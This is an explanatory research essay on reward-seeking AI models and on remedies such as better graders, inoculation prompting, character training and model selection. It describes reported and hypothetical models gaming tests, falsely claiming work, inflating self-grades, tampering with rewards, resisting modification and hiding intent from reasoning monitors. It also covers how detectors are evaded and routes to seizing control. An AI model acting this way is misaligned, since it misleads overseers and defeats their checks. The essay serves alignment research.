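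## How the failures of a reward-seeker differ from those of other proxies

A coding agent that always edits the file named in a bug report fails when the report names the wrong file, whether or not anyone checks its work. A reward-seeking agent finds the right file in that case, as long as it expects the grader to check its work. It fails when the tests are faulty, when it can tamper with them, or when it thinks nobody will score the work. The table compares idealised versions of the two agents.

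| | Ordinary proxy | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers failure | Inputs on which the proxy and the intended goal differ, usually unfamiliar ones | Grading that is absent, mistaken or open to manipulation, even on familiar inputs |
| What corrective training changes | The rule that links inputs to outputs | Possibly only beliefs about what the grader rewards in that setting |
| What a good evaluation score shows | The proxy does no harm on inputs like those in the evaluation | The system does well when it expects that kind of grading |
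| What greater capability does | Makes the system better at reaching the wrong target | Makes it better at predicting graders and eventually at influencing them |

### Failures on familiar tasks

The agent in CoinRun missed the coin because the coin had moved, but a reward-seeker can fail even on a task just like thousands it has trained on. Suppose the coding agent gets the 29 February bug twice, and the second time there is a note in the project folder that the automatic tests are out of service. The note doesn't change the right fix, so an agent that edits the named file does the same thing both times. A reward-seeking agent may fix the bug the first time and only claim to have fixed it the second time.

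Faulty grading causes failures even when the grader is clearly present. In one transcript hand-picked by Højmark and colleagues, a model added an unrelated string-parsing pattern to its code because a hidden grading script in its workspace checked for one. In their evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, both early and late o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples.

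An agent can learn an ordinary proxy even when the grader is perfect. CoinRun rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the agent learned to pursue something else, which is an inner gap between what training rewards and what the agent learns. A reward-seeker has learned to pursue what training scores, so when its grader is faulty, its failures come from the outer gap between the score and the intended goal. When there is no grader, its failures depend on how it generalises. People disagree about whether to call reward-seeking a kind of goal misgeneralisation, perhaps because a reward-seeker can fail in both ways.

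### When a system can influence its own grade

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests an extreme case of grading that is open to manipulation. A language model answers a question, then grades its own answer between 0 and 1 and receives that grade as its reward. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement that produces a reward instead of doing the task.

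Suppose honest work earns at most *r* per round, where *r* is below 1, and the model can always give itself a grade of 1. Doing so doesn't reduce what it can earn in later rounds, so manipulation is the best strategy and earns at least 1 − *r* more per round than honest work. If honest work earns 0.2, manipulation earns 0.8 more.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, the model graded itself and that grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external score. In a third, it gave no grade.

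When Llama's grade for its own summaries was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. The version that gave no grade reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect on training. Control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that was present without that control. Some of that overconfidence may come from the external score, which measures overlap with a reference summary and can be low for a good summary that uses different words.

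Inflation was lower, at about 0.20, on sentiment, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do the task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

These results show reward hacking, but not necessarily reward-seeking, because a model could learn to write a high number without representing that number as its reward. Africa and Ting also warn that a model with more situational awareness might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether developers deploy it.

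In 2024 Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether milder misbehaviour leads to reward tampering. They trained a model on tasks that began with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and checked whether this training led it to change its own reward. It did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, the figure Turner cites. Højmark and colleagues cite the experiment to support their claim that a reward-seeker might, in the limit, try to seize the reward process.

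In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### What corrective training teaches

Suppose the coding agent sometimes reports that it ran tests when it didn't. The developers add a checker that compares each report with the agent's execution log, and penalise false claims on 1,000 coding tasks. If the false claims came from a habit of optimistic phrasing, training weakens the habit, and the agent's reports on other kinds of work may improve too. A reward-seeker may learn only that the developers now check coding reports against logs. It could still falsely claim to have read all 50 papers it was asked to summarise, because that task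 leaves no such log.

The failures differ in degree. Ordinary habits can also survive outside the situations where developers penalised them, and a reward-seeker might draw the broader conclusion that graders catch lies.

Højmark and colleagues cite, as evidence for such narrow learning, an experiment by Schoen and colleagues that tried to train models not to work covertly against what people want. This anti-scheming training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. That fits the idea that the model learned what to do in front of a grader, but it doesn't rule out that the training also changed the model's preferences. Poor generalisation is also a separate problem from the training's effects fading over time. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites the same study as finding that anti-scheming training degraded only slightly during further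 capabilities training.

The same feature makes a reward-seeker easy to redirect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such a system can change its behaviour after very little new training data, because it mostly needs to update its beliefs about what earns reward and can work out the rest. If developers improve the grader, behaviour may therefore improve quickly wherever the system believes that grader applies.

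### What a good score shows

An evaluation can expose an ordinary proxy if it includes enough inputs on which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, but a reward-seeker treats the evaluation as another grader. Suppose developers think there is a 60% chance that their model pursues the intended goal, a 30% chance that it follows an ordinary proxy and a 10% chance that it seeks reward. They run an alignment evaluation that a model with the intended goal or a reward-seeker would pass 95% of the time, and a model following an ordinary proxy only 20% of the time.

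| Possible model | Before the evaluation | Chance of passing | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the intended goal | 60% | 95% | 79% |
| Follows an ordinary proxy | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Seeks reward | 10% | 95% | 13% |

The pass is good news overall, but it also makes reward-seeking slightly more likely. The intended goal is still six times as probable as reward-seeking. More evaluations of the same kind would continue to rule out ordinary proxies without changing that ratio. Evaluations that the model does not recognise could change the ratio, and so could methods that change the model's beliefs. One such method showed how much the late o3 checkpoint's promise-keeping depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

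Evaluators can also reward the wrong answer. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) quotes an example in which someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could cheerfully say yes, or it could explain that it wants various things, in some sense of "want", and that some of them would not help people. Raters would probably prefer the first reply even if the second were true. Their ratings would then penalise an honest model that never thinks about reward and give a reward-seeking model a reason to lie.

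A system that has learned an ordinary proxy plans better and avoids more obstacles in pursuit of the wrong goal as it becomes more capable. Its failures can then do more damage, but they are still easy to provoke with an input on which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. A more capable reward-seeker misjudges its graders less often, so its visible failures become rarer, including the kind that had alerted developers to the problem.

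### When no grader exists

Suppose a company installs the coding agent on its own servers, where no tests run, nobody rates the patches and the agent's parameters no longer change. An agent that fixes bugs for the user's sake carries on as before, but it is much less clear what a reward-seeker does. Højmark and colleagues write that the approval it was tracking is now undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intend.

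How a reward-seeker fails depends partly on which reward it seeks. Carlsmith points out that a system could seek the reward an episode will actually receive, or the reward the episode would receive if someone chose it for evaluation. In the first case, the system might try to get its episode included in training so that it can receive reward. In the second, it behaves as though someone were grading it even when nobody is.

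A system could also keep optimising for one particular grader. A model trained in 2023 might go on doing what the 2023 grader would have rewarded, even after its developers replace that grader. Carlsmith thinks this is less likely, because any further training with the new grader would penalise a model that still followed the old one. He calls the subject "extremely messy" and wants experiments to replace this kind of speculation.

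Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers makes a related distinction. A system that *conditions on being in training* acts as if it were in the most likely scenario where it is still in training, however strong the evidence that it is not. A system that doesn't condition on this gives reward less weight as training becomes less likely, so its other motives matter more.

For example, suppose a careful fix is worth 1 to the agent if someone scores the task and nothing otherwise, and the extra care is worth −0.1 because the agent also likes to finish quickly. An agent that doesn't condition on being graded takes care only when it thinks the chance of grading is above 10%, so at 2% it does careless work. An agent that does condition on being graded still takes care at 2%, because it acts as though the chance were 100%.

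Training gives some advantage to the agent that conditions on being graded, since the other will occasionally mistake a training task for real use and lose reward by being careless. But if the estimated chance of grading never falls below 30% during training, both agents take care on every training task, and training favours neither. They behave differently only in real use, when the estimate falls to 2%. Redwood Research therefore doubts that the pressure towards conditioning is always strong.

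The other motives may be good or bad. A system with some concern for its users might do better work once it stops thinking about the score, while one with even a slight interest in gaining power might use the opportunity to seek it.

Deployment does not always remove the grader either, because developers may keep sampling the model's conversations, scoring them and updating the model. Conversely, a model could escape its developers' control while still in training. Carlsmith therefore prefers to ask whether the model can escape the threat of modification, and whether it can recognise when it has the chance.

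### Reward as an end and as a means

An AI that seeks reward as a means to something else need not be sinister. It might want its designers to get raises and know that its high scores will help them. But Carlsmith is concerned with *schemers*, which do well in training in order to gain power later for themselves or for other AIs.

A schemer and a system that wants reward for its own sake can behave identically as long as a grader has power over them, but they differ in how far ahead they look. A system that wants reward on the current episode doesn't care what happens afterwards. (Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training pushes the system to do well, which may be longer or shorter than one conversation.) A schemer cares about something beyond the episode, so it has no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they can no longer affect that.

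Deceptive alignment is the best-known version of this, as in the agent that went to corner A during training to keep its goal of reaching corner B. Carlsmith compares such a system to a person who wants to compose music, but whose employer has attached a machine to their brain that keeps adjusting it to make them better at engineering widgets. The person might engineer widgets as well as they can, hoping the machine will leave their love of music alone until they can get free.

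It isn't clear that this would work. The machine may keep adjusting the brain of someone who is already a good engineer, and the love of music may change too. Similarly, training continues to alter a system that scores well, and may change its goals, especially if they are closely connected to its skills. A schemer also needs a good enough chance of gaining power later to make up for what it gives up in the meantime.

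Carlsmith nevertheless put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat more capable than humans and was trained on varied real-world tasks with standard 2023 methods. He says that he is "just pulling a number from my gut".

He mostly avoids the term "deceptive alignment", partly because it suggests that the system behaves as its developers intend during training. A system acting to protect its goals behaves well only by the grader's standards. If a unit test is faulty, the system has every reason to submit incorrect code that passes.

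### Reward, return and influence

Reward is one link in a longer chain. An action leads to rewards, the training algorithm combines these into a *return* for that action, the return determines how much training strengthens the action, and the result shapes the deployed system. The AIs that Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers aim to influence the deployed system, or aim for something just before that influence in the chain. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests judging how strongly training favours a motive by its place in such a chain.

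By that standard, several motives do about equally well in training, but they lead to different risks.

| What the system wants | How it differs from the others | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Takes a large reward now even if developers will then refuse to deploy it | Seizing control of the grader if the episode is long enough |
| Return on the current action | Disregards anything that counts only towards other actions | Cooperation between actions, though this may be hard to arrange |
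| Influence through deployment | Gives up reward if that helps it stay in use | Hiding misbehaviour until developers can no longer remove it |

The return on an action at time *t* is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose the coding agent plans a fix, writes it and tests it, then receives a single reward of 1 at the end. With γ = 1, all three actions have a return of 1. An agent that cares about the return on each action and one that cares about the whole episode then behave identically, so training cannot separate them.

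If developers score one action separately, the choice that maximizes the return on that action can lower the return on the others. Suppose a reviewer adds 0.3 to the return on the planning step alone when the plan looks impressive, and an impressive plan lowers the chance of a successful fix from 100% to 80%. The expected return on the planning step is 1.1 with the impressive plan and 1 with the plain one, so an agent that cares only about that return chooses the impressive plan, and the expected return on each of the other two steps falls to 0.8. Redwood Research thinks this kind of selfishness could make a system safer, because no single action is enough to take over the world, but it doesn't put much trust in cooperation between actions being difficult.

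An influence-seeker wants to be the system that is used after training. Like a schemer, it cares about selection, but the typical one looks ahead only to the next decision about which model to use. The essay regards it as about as plausible as a reward-seeker and much harder to catch.

An *honest test* can distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker or a schemer. Developers give the system real control over its weights and reward inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it that they have done so. A system that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows that developers may then refuse to use the system. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline in order to keep its motives hidden.

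The test works only if the system believes the offer. Suppose normal work earns a reward of 1, the maximum is 10, and developers who are lying will stop the system and penalise it by 5. If the system thinks the offer is honest with probability *q*, accepting is worth 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than normal work earns only when *q* is above 40%. Training against systems that accept might only teach them to distrust the offer, so the corrective training would again change a belief. It might also favour influence-seekers, which decline the offer whether or not they believe it.

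Redwood Research describes these motives as idealised and expects real ones to be mixed. The arguments are based on what each motive would gain in training, and no experiment has yet produced all three kinds and compared them.

### How dangerous a reward-seeker is

A system that only wants a high score on its present task is, in several respects, much less frightening than a schemer. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists three reasons. Most fitness-seekers want something that is easy to provide, so they often have no need to overthrow anybody. They are also selfish, since each cares about its own episode and gains nothing from another's success. Finally, they are easier to notice at first, because an agent that cares only about the present task can't wait for a better opportunity and may not mind being found out later.

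A reward-seeker's selfishness could help developers who use one copy of the model to monitor another. The monitor can earn its own reward by reporting the other copy, whereas a schemer might protect a copy that shares its goals. A reward-seeker may also do good work wherever it expects competent grading. This could continue long after training if it acts as though someone might still be scoring it.

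Much of this depends on the length of an episode. A system that gets its reward after a single coding task has little time to do anything drastic, but a system that treats a year of work as one episode could more realistically get a high score by seizing the reward process. The monitoring argument also weakens as models improve. Once a copy can misbehave in ways developers wouldn't recognise even after careful inspection, reporting it would no longer bring the monitor a reward.

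Redwood Research describes four ways in which even fairly unambitious fitness-seekers could contribute to people losing control of AI:

- They do work that looks good wherever someone can check it and is poor elsewhere. AI safety research is hard to check, so developers could become confident in bad plans.
- Their motives change during use. One copy might acquire a long-term goal and pass it to others through shared memory or further training.
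- A hostile person or another AI bribes them, which could be cheap for the same reason that satisfying them is cheap.
- Very capable systems take control because force has become the most reliable way to secure the outcome they want, even a modest one.

The first of these doesn't require a very powerful system. Current models already write special cases to pass tests and play down problems in their own work. But they might do so out of habit, and their work on hard-to-check tasks might be poor because they had little useful feedback on it. The other three depend on more general intelligence and on guesses about how motives change, and Redwood Research calls the analysis "inherently speculative".

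Easily noticed signs of reward-seeking are also less of a safeguard if developers respond by training until the signs disappear. This training might produce a system that pursues the intended goal, but it could instead produce a reward-seeker that has learned which signs developers look for. Under competitive pressure, developers might also deploy a model they know has the wrong motives, because its work is valuable and its misbehaviour so far has been minor.

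## Remedies other than more varied data

Adding more tasks changes how often each input appears in training. Developers can also improve the grader, change the instructions under which a model earns its reward, or shape the model's motives before reinforcement learning. When several models score equally well, developers can look for other evidence to choose between them.

### Better graders

In the coding example, repairing 15 of the 20 faulty sets of tests would cut the grader-follower's lead from 2% of the tasks to 0.5%. Even this partial repair can make following the grader a net loss, because reasoning about the grader takes effort. If that effort reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 per task, following the grader yields a net gain of 0.01 per task with 20 faulty sets and a net loss of 0.005 with 5.

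Khursheed and colleagues provide some evidence that protecting the tests reduces hacking. They trained two versions of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on coding environments in which hacking earned reward. They also trained both versions on bug-fixing tasks whose tests they restored before grading, so that editing the tests gained nothing. They then gave the models programming problems whose tests contradict the task, so that only a hack can pass them. After training on the hackable environments, one version hacked 52% of these problems and the other 13%. After training with protected tests, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%.

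The two kinds of training used different tasks, and each version had only one run with protected tests, so the comparison is rough. Protecting the tests also didn't prevent every side effect. In a separate evaluation of honesty under pressure, the rate of lying rose from about 18% to 25% in one version and 23% in the other.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), study how good a grader has to be before it is safe to optimise. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with the reward that the grader gives. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

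*J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>grader</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>grader</sub>(π′)

where *J* is the total reward a policy earns on average. Moving from π to π′ then improves the score and makes the real outcome worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A grader that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A grader that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, but nothing for the kitchen, seems safer. As long as the robot always or never cleans a given room, this grader never gives a higher score to a result that the owner values less.

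That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The grader scores the first policy 1 and the second 0.5, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and all policies that choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Over this set of policies, a grader that ranks any policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless the grader or the true reward rates every policy equally.

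The proof relies on the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum,

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) · *F*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*)

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *F*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore favours one direction of change in these frequencies. If two reward functions favour different directions, some change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other, and random policies can make small changes in any possible direction.

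Considering only policies that the grader already rates as nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help. But for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, any true reward has some imperfect but informative grader that is unhackable. This is little help with language models, which choose words using probabilities that training can adjust in small steps.

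Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A grader counts as hackable even if it wrongly scores only policies that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing grader would give a low score to an agent that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes, but that error doesn't matter in practice. The theorem therefore shows only that training with an imperfect grader can go wrong. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

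Even a perfect grader would at best give equal scores to a model that seeks reward and one that pursues the intended goal. It also wouldn't change a model that already seeks reward, which would fix bugs for as long as it expected sound tests.

### Asking for the behaviour that training rewards

If developers cannot repair the grader, they can change their instructions to match what it rewards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, both developed this method. It has four steps:

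1. Collect training examples that teach something useful but also show an unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the visible test.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour.
3. Train the model to give the original responses to these altered prompts.
4. Use the trained model with ordinary prompts, without the instruction.

With the added instruction, the model learns from the examples to cheat when someone asks it to cheat, rather than when someone asks for working code.

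Wichers and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, using simple Python problems. Every training response hard-coded the answer to the one test shown in the prompt, and they checked the trained model's solutions against two further tests. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training. They suggest that the model still learned correct syntax and instruction-following from the hacked responses. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

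The method can also work against an ordinary shortcut. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive and all others were neutral or negative. During training, they instructed the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance. When they reversed the correlation in the test, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The training data contained no inputs that separated the shortcut from the intended task, so the remedy worked without more varied data. However, the researchers had to know the shortcut, because instructions that named a different feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

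Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

One proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training pushes less strongly on the model's general behaviour. Suppose an adjustable number *z* determines the probability *p* of answering in Spanish, through the sigmoid function. Training on a Spanish answer raises *z* in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model would otherwise use Spanish 1% of the time, 1 − *p* is 0.99, but if the instruction already raises *p* to 95%, it is only 0.05.

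Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In a sycophancy experiment by Wichers and colleagues, asking the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than asking it to "respond as if" it was. They suggest testing instructions before training and choosing ones that strongly elicit the unwanted behaviour. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The test did not work for the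 Qwen model in the coding experiment, because before training that model did not follow instructions and so never hacked when asked to.

An inoculation instruction could tell the coding agent to make the tests pass even where they are wrong. An agent that does what its users ask would then treat 1900 as a leap year and pass all 1,000 tasks. The developers would not need to know which 20 sets of tests were faulty. A reward-seeker would also pass every task, so its lead would become another tie. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy because it reduces the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour.

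Both 2025 papers used supervised training on fixed responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and an instruction to hack could make it try more hacks. To avoid this, Wichers and colleagues suggest that future work generate responses from the ordinary prompt and add the instruction only when training the model on them.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Inoculation has also been used to remedy *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Reward hacking can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt hacking increases misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They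 attribute this to the model treating the grader's approval and doing the task as different targets.

Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets that caused emergent misalignment. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but when tested without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. A model trained on insecure code with the instruction also still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when its prompt included "You write secure code".

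Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined this problem more systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. In one condition, they also told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which made the prompts resemble the coding data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

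| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Later training on good examples did not fully solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

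The cue can be more ordinary than a code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation produced the same pattern. In three datasets it prevented misbehaviour on plain questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the prompt contained the inoculation instruction or a harmless instruction with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. This effect was usually weaker when the training responses came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they would in reinforcement learning for language models, but it did not disappear.

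Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation in its production reinforcement learning, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training on human feedback. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues are small and artificial, but they think the remedies may still be worth using because they often eliminate misbehaviour on plain questions and make it less frequent when a cue is present.

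None of this shows that the models had beliefs about a grader, since a model can learn to misbehave in prompts that look like code without thinking about who scores the code. But if reward-seeking develops in tasks that look graded, training good behaviour in ordinary conversation might not remove it from those tasks.

### Motives taught before reinforcement learning

If two motives earn the same reward, training tends to favour the one that is already more common. Developers could therefore try to make the intended motive more common first. *Character training*, for example, teaches a model to follow a written account of how it should behave, often called a constitution. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether this protects a model when later rewards contradict the constitution.

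Their constitution for gpt-oss-20b had five rules. Three required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two required it to favour America and to prefer six listed cheeses. The model had done neither before, so these two rules gave a clear measure of what it had learned. The model trained on about 13,000 synthetic documents describing the rules, then on example answers that followed them. Finally, a judge model rewarded it for helpful answers that broke none of the rules. After this, it almost always chose a listed cheese over an unlisted one.

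The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as maths problems and penalised it for answering harmful requests written plainly. The table shows the share of new harmful requests written as maths problems that received a seriously harmful answer. Ranges cover different constitutions and starting points.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
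| Ordinary gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | at most 1.4% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, with the constitution still rewarded on other prompts | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training delayed the harmful behaviour but did not prevent it. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm reached 59% after 60 steps, so the delay didn't depend on the rule that the reward contradicted.

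Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon", so they had not simply forgotten the rules. Ordinary gpt-oss-20b reasoned this way before 34% of its harmful answers. Putting the constitution back into the prompt reduced harmful answers somewhat, but most of the training's effect remained.

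The coding experiments gave similar results. Character-trained models learned to hack in the hackable environments despite the rule against gaming evaluations. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of each training step, didn't reduce hacking on coding problems. But on written tasks that stated an exploitable scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it expresses gratitude, the models hacked about half as often as ordinary gpt-oss-20b after the same training. So the effects of character training lasted better outside the kind of task where hacking had earned reward.

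The researchers also compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from loyalty to America. The reasons made little difference to what the models did after the opposing training. However, the researchers character-trained only one model on each version, all from the same small base model, and designed the later rewards to favour misbehaviour.

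A further experiment, on gpt-oss-20b with no character training, comes closer to reward-seeking. Some harmful requests began with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be John, one of the model's graders, who gave low scores to hedging and partial answers. The researchers rewarded harmful answers only when this paragraph was present. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of new harmful requests with the paragraph and under 1% without it.

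In its reasoning, the model cited the grader's wishes as a reason to comply before 94% of the harmful answers, and noted that the conversation might be a test before 22% of them. It also gave harmful answers when the paragraph was paraphrased, and did so less often when the paragraph was changed so that the user denied being a grader.

The model's stated reason fits reward-seeking, and the model was right that John's presence predicted reward. But it could also have learned the paragraph as a trigger and then written a plausible explanation. Its response to the paraphrase suggests it had learned something about the paragraph's meaning, while its response to the denials suggests the wording mattered too. The researchers ran this experiment once, so it doesn't show how reliably such training has this effect or whether character training would reduce it.

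Other studies disagree about how long the effects of early training last. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Baines and colleagues (2026) found that a small fraction of conflicting examples erased the effects of alignment training on documents. Jose and Stastny (2026) found that documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack. Early training may therefore help most when later rewards favor neither the intended goal nor reward-seeking.

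### Choosing between models that score the same

When two models earn the same reward, developers need evidence beyond the training score to choose between them. In DivDis, a person labels a few photographs on which image classifiers disagree, and those labels are used to choose a classifier. The equivalent for coding agents would be to have a careful expert read the patches.

It matters which patches the expert reads. Suppose one agent fixes every bug and another does whatever passes the tests, including on the 20 tasks with faulty tests. If the expert reads the patches for 50 tasks chosen at random from the 1,000, the chance that none of the 50 has a faulty test is more than one in three. If the developers instead run both agents on all 1,000 tasks and compare the patches, the expert can read just those for the 20 tasks where the two agents' patches differ in substance.

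If all the tests were sound, the expert might find no difference between the two agents' patches. Developers would then have to look inside the model, or see how it behaves when it holds different beliefs about the grader, as contrastive finetuning does.

If developers use a good check in training, the model may learn to satisfy it. Suppose an expert review becomes part of the reward on 50 of 10,000 tasks. A reward-seeker that can recognise those tasks has a reason to work carefully on them, but no new reason to do so on the other 9,950. If the developers keep the review out of training, the model gets no reward for learning what the expert looks for, so the result is better evidence of the model's behaviour elsewhere.

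Monitors that read a model's reasoning have the same problem. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that such monitors caught reward hacking in coding far better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. But when training penalised the reasoning the monitors flagged, models learned to hide their intent.

Suppose that, on a task with a faulty test, a hack earns a reward of 1, an honest fix earns 0, and training subtracts 0.6 whenever the written reasoning reveals a hack. A hack that the model reasons about openly earns 0.4, and one that it doesn't mention earns 1, so the penalty favours hiding the hack over disclosing it. With a sound test, an honest fix also earns 1, which ties with an unmentioned hack if the hack still passes.

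Khursheed and colleagues followed the usual advice and did not reward or penalise the models' reasoning. The reasoning remained informative, and a monitor could have looked for a model arguing that its rules did not apply. On one set of realistic software tasks, monitors still caught fewer hacks by the character-trained models than by ordinary gpt-oss-20b, mostly because the models hacked different tasks. On the 70 tasks that every model hacked, monitors caught both groups about equally often.

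Using a detector to reject models puts less pressure on them to hide reward-seeking than training them against the detector does. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate models seek reward, and a detector flags 24 of those 30 and no others. If the developers discard the flagged models, 76 remain, of which 6 (about 8%) seek reward. If they instead retrain the 24 until the detector no longer flags them, and half stop seeking reward while the other half only learn to hide it, all 100 models pass and 18% of them seek reward.

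Real developers can't afford to train 100 large models and throw away a quarter of them. They are more likely to adjust the training method and try again, and each new attempt is another chance to produce a model that the detector misses. The models that pass could include fitness-seekers that hide their motives to stay in use. A detector therefore gives stronger evidence if developers use it rarely and do not choose their training methods based on its results.

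The checks also need to cover conditions in which the model might misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest using prompts that resemble the training data, especially any part that might have rewarded bad behaviour.
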